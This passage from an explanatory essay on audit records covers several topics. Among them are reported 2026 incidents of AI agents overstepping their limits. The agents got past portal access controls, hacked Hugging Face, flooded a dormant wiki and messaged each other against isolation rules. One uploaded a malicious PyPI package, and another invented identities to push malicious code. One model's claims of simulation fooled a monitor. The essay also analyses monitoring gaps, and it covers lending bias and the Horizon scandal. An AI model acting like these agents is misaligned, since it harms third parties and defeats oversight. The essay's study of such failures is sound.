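Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Services Australia had logs, and its staff went through them after the notice arrived to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described.

Here too, the set-up is separate from the agent's conduct. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that in some cases its models had lacked ideal restrictions, while in others they had used their internet access in unintended ways. A missing restriction is an error of omission in the written specification, like the missing menu option in Florida's benefits form. Getting past a portal's access controls to answer a question about medical spending is the agent's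 conduct. The public reports do not establish how much a missing restriction contributed to the Medicare incident. They describe the agent only as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

### Fifty petabytes

The Medicare incident was one of many. On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes the company as saying that some of these were governments, universities and public agencies, partly because models with research tasks often go to authoritative sources. The number of parties notified soon passed 100.

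OpenAI estimated that the records came to about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, and expected the review, which covers tests back to November 2025, to take months. Information Age reported that the review costs more than US$500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, and uses 7,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models.

Those sums are far too small for a language model to have read everything. If all 50 petabytes were plain text, at about four bytes per token, they would contain 12.5 quadrillion tokens. Reading them once at $1.25 per million tokens, the price of GPT-5 in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study, would cost about $15.6 billion. At $500,000 a day, that would take 85 years. OpenAI pays less than its customers do, and much of the data may be images or copies. Even so, the review must depend heavily on filters that discard most of the material unread, and it cannot find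 problems in what they discard.

The volume also slows the review. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales state website and historical, non-public data on bushfires. OpenAI found this only on 29 September, seven weeks after it had documented the Medicare incident. This time it informed the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Notification was quicker than before, but discovering the access had still taken months. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that in mid-October the company disclosed four further incidents, two of which it rated "critical", and that these too had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months.

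Searching the records while they are still small would avoid much of this. If OpenAI had filtered each day's transcripts on the day it stored them, the total amount of reading might have been the same, but the Medicare incident could have surfaced in June. But in June, the filter would have had to look for something nobody had yet described. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and OpenAI found the Australian incidents in a review that followed the same event. People can only filter for problems they know to look for, which is a good reason to publish incidents early.

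### Seen but not understood

People at OpenAI had seen one of the signs months before the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's account of the incident, the company meant its agents to work in isolation from each other in most training and evaluation settings. But as early as May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board. Nobody understood at the time what this meant, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). Not For Private Gain is a campaign group critical of OpenAI, but OpenAI's account also dates the start of the message board to its May and June training runs.

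The team had a record of the agents' messages and could check it against a clear rule that agents should be isolated. People with other work to do apparently treated the result as a curiosity. When heavy activity later crashed the service the agents were using, OpenAI rebuilt it and in doing so wiped the message board, destroying part of the evidence.

The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know until about a week later, because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, staff noticed suspicious internal activity and stopped the cybersecurity tests on 19 July, and connected the activity with the attack on 20 July. Hugging Face had noticed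 the intrusion on its own and reported it to the police.

Even after that, OpenAI's understanding changed. It first regarded the case mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that its models had been resorting to unapproved methods to solve hard tasks. The later conclusion calls for a wider search, because someone who suspects a habit of the models has to look beyond the vulnerability and what passed through it to other tasks, including harmless ones such as research on medical spending.

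Outsiders sometimes recognise a pattern first. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A count of edits per month would have exposed the activity, but a dormant wiki has nobody checking its edits. The day after the report, OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

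On 16 September the company published a framework for such disclosures, along with six incidents it had not reported before. In one, from October 2025, a model being tested on its citations could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that file. The public learned of this eleven months later. Under the framework, researchers report incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This should shorten the time between recognising an incident and disclosing it, but it does not help to find incidents that no researcher has noticed.

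### An alert at the UK's AI Security Institute

UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026 and contained it within about an hour of the first alert. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

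On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The institute then went through all 122 runs, which contained over 212,000 messages according to *AI Security Incident Case*, a page by the security company NSFOCUS. Cyber Daily reports that the institute published its findings on 4 August, after notifying GitHub, where much of the activity took place.

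The hour, though impressive, is counted from the alert. The agents' behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the monitoring detected it. The institute says it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. Its general network monitoring detected the traffic "after the fact", and only because one agent used Tor. The same behaviour over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

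The alert worked well because Tor traffic from a test system is unusual enough for someone to take an alert about it seriously, and because the alert reached people who knew the test and could stop it. A live alert for every transcript containing a web address would be impractical, since Anthropic's first scan flagged one transcript in 52 on similar signs. Knight's 97 emails were about something just as unusual, but no one was responsible for reading them.

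UK AISI's set-up errors differed from Anthropic's. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off some of the model developers' safeguards to measure what the models could do. But nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet, a point the law firm Pinsent Masons highlights from the institute's technical report. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This specification error may have pushed agents to look outside the test, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some did so even with correct instructions.

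### Where the time went

The table divides the delay in each case into the four stages. Where the sources give only a month, it shows the smallest and largest possible number of days.

| Case | Recording | Searching | Recognising | Notifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, emails | At once | Nobody searched before trading began | Never, from the emails | Knight itself bore the loss |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | At once | 84 to 113 days | 1 day | 3 days |
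| Anthropic, fourth incident | At once | At least 182 days, including recognition | | By 9 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | At once | Up to 54 days, including recognition | | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI, New South Wales website | At once | 91 to 120 days, including recognition | | About 2 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | At once | About a week | 1 day | Hugging Face already knew |
| UK AISI | At once | Up to 3 days | Within an hour | GitHub within a week |

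Recording was not the slow step in any of these cases. For the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, searching took at least 95% of the time between the event and the notice. In the Medicare case, notifying took at least a third of that time. The clearest example of slow recognition does not fit the table, because OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May, before the attack on Hugging Face.

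The table leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, and their delays are still growing, so the real average delay is probably longer. UK AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

All three organisations responded by promising more monitoring while tests are running. This is aimed at the longest delay, and Anthropic has some evidence that it would work. It ran its new monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run has ended missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. In that transcript, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true even though it had read the full record.

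## What records cannot show

A complete record can still mislead its reader, as the Claude Mythos 5 transcript misled Anthropic's monitor. Other records are wrong or inaccessible, and some lack the decisive fact because it never occurred.

### Outcomes that never happen

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for their hearing only if a judge has released them. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes are known, so the people with known outcomes are not a random sample.

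Suppose a lender wants to refuse people who are unlikely to repay, and its written rule refuses everyone who has moved house in the past year. Whether the rule is a specification error depends on how well these people would repay, which the lender's records cannot show because it never lends to them.

| | Accepted | Refused | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 570 | unknown | 570 to 970 |
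| Defaulted | 30 | unknown | 30 to 430 |
| Default rate | 5% | 0% to 100% | 3% to 43% |

The 5% would be the same even if all 400 refused applicants were good customers, so it doesn't prove that the rule works. Retraining a model on the lender's own loans can't correct the rule either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which the model accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone of that type succeeds. The data then favour an ever more extreme version of the same model, because they include no outcomes for refused applicants that could count against it.

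*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how misleading data on accepted borrowers can be. In a simulation, these data put the default rate among applicants a model would accept at 1.4%, when the true rate was 21%. In data from Monedo, a real lender that had approved some loans at random, the estimate of the same measure was typically off by about 3.6 percentage points, so the simulation probably exaggerates the problem for lenders like Monedo.

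The most direct remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If the lender approves 40 of the 400 and 12 default, it can estimate a default rate of 30% for all 400, with a margin of about 14 points either way. That narrows the possible default rate for all 1,000 applicants from 3–43% to about 9–21%. With loans of €1,000, the 12 defaults would cost up to €12,000. The lender could learn more for the same money by choosing whom to approve instead of approving at random. *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes a way to rank further outcomes by how much uncertainty they would remove for their cost.

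Forty loans provide little evidence about a single rule. If the lender had initially refused ten of the 40 borrowers only because they had moved house, and all ten repay, it has a reason to doubt the rule. But even if the true default rate for such borrowers were 25%, all ten would repay about 6% of the time.

A lender can learn some of the missing outcomes without taking new risks by comparing reviewers who differ in strictness. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The strict one accepts 600, of whom 30 default, and the lenient one accepts 800, of whom 64 default. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, the extra 200 loans led to 34 defaults, so 83% of these borrowers repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences to test an algorithm. In this example, the algorithm would refuse 200 of the lenient officer's 800 borrowers, and the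 lender would compare the default rate among the remaining 600 with the strict officer's 5%.

This works only if applicants are assigned to officers at random, and it reveals nothing about the 200 people whom even the lenient officer refuses. Officers may also notice things in an interview that nobody writes down. In that case, the data may give only a range of answers, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

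Sometimes the outcome exists but nobody has checked it. A patient has a disease whether or not a doctor tests for it, so a hospital can test a random sample of the patients it would normally send home. (Medical researchers call the distortion from testing only selected patients *verification bias*, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains.) But if a treatment decision prevents anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered, deciding at random would be unethical. For such cases, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' guesses, which it acknowledges are imperfect. An expert who shares the designers' assumptions will probably make the same guesses the designers would.

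### The Post Office's Horizon records

Sub-postmasters run local branches of the British Post Office. From about 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system, and the Post Office expected them to pay for any shortfall it showed. The Post Office suspended some, ended the contracts of others and prosecuted many. *When Computer Says No* (Clapton, 2024) puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900.

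A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The full judgment is among the documents of the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026).

Horizon's bugs were mostly programming faults, but one deficiency was closer to a specification error. Branches sold lottery tickets on a separate system, and Horizon could not receive those sales automatically. The Post Office's corrections to lottery accounts came to £22.8 million in 2007 and fell below £1 million in 2012, the year the Post Office introduced an automatic feed. The corrections had already dropped to £4.5 million in 2011, so the feed can't have caused the whole fall. The judge nevertheless concluded that the feed filled a gap in the system and had nothing to do with careless sub-postmasters.

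Fujitsu kept a secure store of audit data that was meant to contain everything that happened at the counter, down to single keystrokes. Nobody was supposed to be able to change an entry once it was written. The judge called these data the best available evidence of what had happened. Yet the Post Office did not consult them before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. It relied on management data from another system, Credence, which did not record every keystroke. To see the audit data, it had to ask Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds for each request beyond a yearly allowance. Some Post Office documents suggest that the charge discouraged requests.

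According to Credence, the sub-postmaster at Lepton reversed a customer's payment of a £76.09 telephone bill in October 2012. He paid the Post Office the money but denied the reversal, and hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over £76.09, and the judge noted that the Post Office would have kept the money if the sub-postmaster had not persisted.

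Sub-postmasters could see far less. The Post Office's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment* lists the records they had, including a transaction log that stayed available for 42 days, later 60. They could not record a dispute in Horizon and had to phone a helpline. Fujitsu's staff could change or delete a branch's data without the sub-postmaster knowing. No log of this access existed before 2009, and until 2015 the log recorded only when users logged on and off. The judge estimated from patchy evidence that Fujitsu used these powers about once a day.

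The Post Office told sub-postmasters who complained that nobody else was having problems, Computer Weekly reports. But in February 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu's files also include cases that its engineers closed under a misleading code after ruling out user error. Anyone who counted the codes would have concluded that Horizon worked better than it did, and the judge rejected a Post Office witness's figures that were based on those codes.

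In court, sub-postmasters also faced a legal presumption that computer evidence is reliable. An independent audit might have helped them. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*, the Post Office decided against one in 2010, and an executive wrote an internal report defending Horizon.

Even the audit data were less reliable than the judge's praise suggests. In a 2010 email published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), Fujitsu estimated that about 35% of the extracts it had supplied since a change of system might contain duplicate transactions. That July, Post Office staff wrote that the problem might have existed since January. According to The Independent, a Fujitsu developer later told the inquiry that 13 transactions were missing from data for a Court of Appeal case. These are emails and testimony rather than findings, but they concern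 the extracts that lawyers and courts would have read.

A hash chain in the store would not have revealed these faults, because they arose when Fujitsu extracted the data. The better protection is a second record that someone else makes at the time of the event. At Lepton, the telephone company and the customer's bank presumably each had one. Communications of the ACM's *On Auditing Audit Trails* describes voting machines that lack such a record. They print their paper trail after the polls close, from the votes already in memory, so any error in a stored vote also appears on paper. If the voter can check the paper before casting the vote, the paper becomes independent evidence.

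Sub-postmasters could print their transactions, but one day's printout from a busy branch would have been as long as a courtroom. An electronic copy they could keep and search would have been far more useful, especially if a third party held a duplicate.

### Stated reasons and resampling

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' reasoning traces, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

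A transcript can show a model giving a reason and then acting, but it cannot show that the reason caused the action, because the model might have acted the same way without it. Anthropic's researchers tested for this by *resampling*. They restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed only the evidence in front of it, let it continue many times and compared how often it took the harmful action. This differs from a replay, which keeps everything the same to check whether the output recurs.

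Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. The table gives approximate results from just before Claude Mythos 5 committed to that plan.

| Evidence in the transcript | Model writes that the target may be real | Model acts outside its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original | 11% | 45% |
| More signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |
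| More signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |

If the model had acted because it thought the internet was simulated, more doubt should have made it act less often. But the doubt rose eightfold and the behaviour hardly changed, which is strong evidence against the simple version of the July explanation.

The model's beliefs may still have mattered. When the researchers inserted a line stating plainly that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of the runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Perhaps it went ahead whenever it could still reason that the target might be fake.

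Resampling also pointed to a different influence, which the model did not mention in the reasons it gave. A reminder of which systems belonged to the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity led it to continue.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It identified its target as real but assumed that it was allowed to attack, and it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its stated reason therefore seems to have somewhat influenced its behaviour, and an explicit list of permitted targets would probably have helped more with this model than with Mythos 5.

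Resampling has weaknesses too. Another model made up the replies from the outside world, and the restarted model could see its earlier harmful actions, which may have made it more likely to continue. Language models also classified the results, and they make errors. Anthropic says it trusts reasoning traces and answers to follow-up questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience with them. That is odd here, since the traces had led the company to the claim it withdrew. The follow-up answers were also unstable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% when told that its operators would not read the answer.

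Outsiders can resample only if they have the same model and a complete transcript. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its interpretation of the reasoning, but repeating the experiment requires access to the model.

### Three bugs and the privacy of users

The transcripts of Anthropic's tests contained few private details about its customers, but ordinary conversations contain many. In 2025, privacy rules protecting those conversations made it harder to find out why Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults.

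| Fault | Began | Models affected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Stray characters appeared, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, perhaps others | 4 and 12 September |

The first sign of the routing fault was a set of user complaints in early August, when it affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread requests among servers made the fault much worse, and two days later it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not connect the two at first. About 30% of the people who used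 Claude Code, its programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in Claude's answers, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported as feedback, so they could not simply look at the bad answers. Anthropic does not say how much these controls delayed the investigation, and it considers its reliance on noisy evaluations the more fundamental problem.

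Someone could have found the routing fault without reading any conversations, from a log of each request's length and the type of server that handled it, by counting the short requests on servers set up for long ones. Stray Thai characters are harder to detect because the evidence is in the text, but a program can count them without showing the text to a person.

In spring 2026, users complained about the quality of Claude Code for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three unrelated product changes that affected different users at different times. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's response as slow. After the 2025 bugs, the company had promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Those evaluations presumably either did not cover the product changes or were not sensitive enough to detect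 their effects.

### How long to keep records and who may read them

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a full log from a benefits system lists the income and children of every household. A thief or a curious employee can do harm with such records even if the system never makes a mistake, but nobody can leak records that the organisation has deleted. People who expect staff to read their conversations may also withhold facts that the system needs. These are good reasons to delete records early and let few people see them.

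A short retention period protects users, but it also protects the organisation by removing evidence of its errors. Some errors emerge only after many months, as in Arkansas. A sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge a shortfall after three months could no longer see the transactions behind it. Even if someone else still has the record, the person who has to prove the error may not get it.

It makes sense to set a separate retention period for each field. An authority could keep amounts, versions and calculation steps for years and delete letters and free text after a few months. A company that runs a chatbot could keep server logs much longer than conversations. Deleting the conversations would still destroy evidence of errors that only the text can show.

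*Redaction* means removing or replacing the details that identify people. The benefits authority could replace household B's name and address with a random code, and store the list matching codes to names elsewhere, under stricter control. An analyst could still find the €90 overpayment, and the authority could use the list to trace the family. But a family with nine children in a small town may be recognisable without its name. Redaction can also remove the field that exposes the error, such as the number of children in the benefits log or patients' race in the study of the health-risk score. Free text is even harder to redact. A program that deletes every company name from an agent's transcript would hide that the agent had attacked a real company.

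*Gated access* leaves the record intact but controls who can use it and what they can take away. For some outside research, Anthropic uses a system called Anthropic Insights, which groups conversations by subject and gives researchers a description of each group and the number of conversations in it, but not the conversations themselves. Researchers can tell whether a certain kind of request is becoming more common, but if they suspect that the software has sorted conversations wrongly, they can't open one to check. Someone investigating a serious error needs more access, as METR did when it examined Anthropic's incidents. The benefits authority could let a program check every full record and allow a caseworker to open only those it flags, plus a small random sample to find out what the program misses.

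### The cost of reading, and mistakes that everyone shares

Storing 100,000 agent transcripts of a million tokens each costs about $10 a month at typical cloud prices. Having a model read them all once costs about $125,000 at GPT-5's price. An organisation can therefore accumulate far more transcripts than it can afford to read, and face a bill like OpenAI's when it has to search them all. Reading a random 2% would cost $2,500, but the sample would have only a 2% chance of including an event that happened once.

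More money does not help if the people who provide the reference share a mistake about what the system should do. Suppose parliament set the family supplement at €240 a month because everyone believed that this covered the extra costs of a large family, when the real costs are €400. The statute, the code, the caseworkers and the second program all use €240. The system does what people intended, so strictly speaking this is not a specification error. Large families are still €160 short every month, yet the payment passes every comparison with the statute.

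Later outcomes might hint at an error. If large families fall behind with their rent more often than small ones, someone may ask whether the supplement is too low. But officials could also blame high rents or bad budgeting. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on judging the decisions of language models, points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes also depend on chance. It adds that it is often impractical to assemble a list of correct choices to compare decisions with.

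The American health-risk score came close to this situation. If the health systems had wanted to help the most expensive patients rather than the sickest, the records would have contained the same gap between Black and white patients, but the score would have passed every check against its purpose. Someone would have had to argue that the purpose was wrong.
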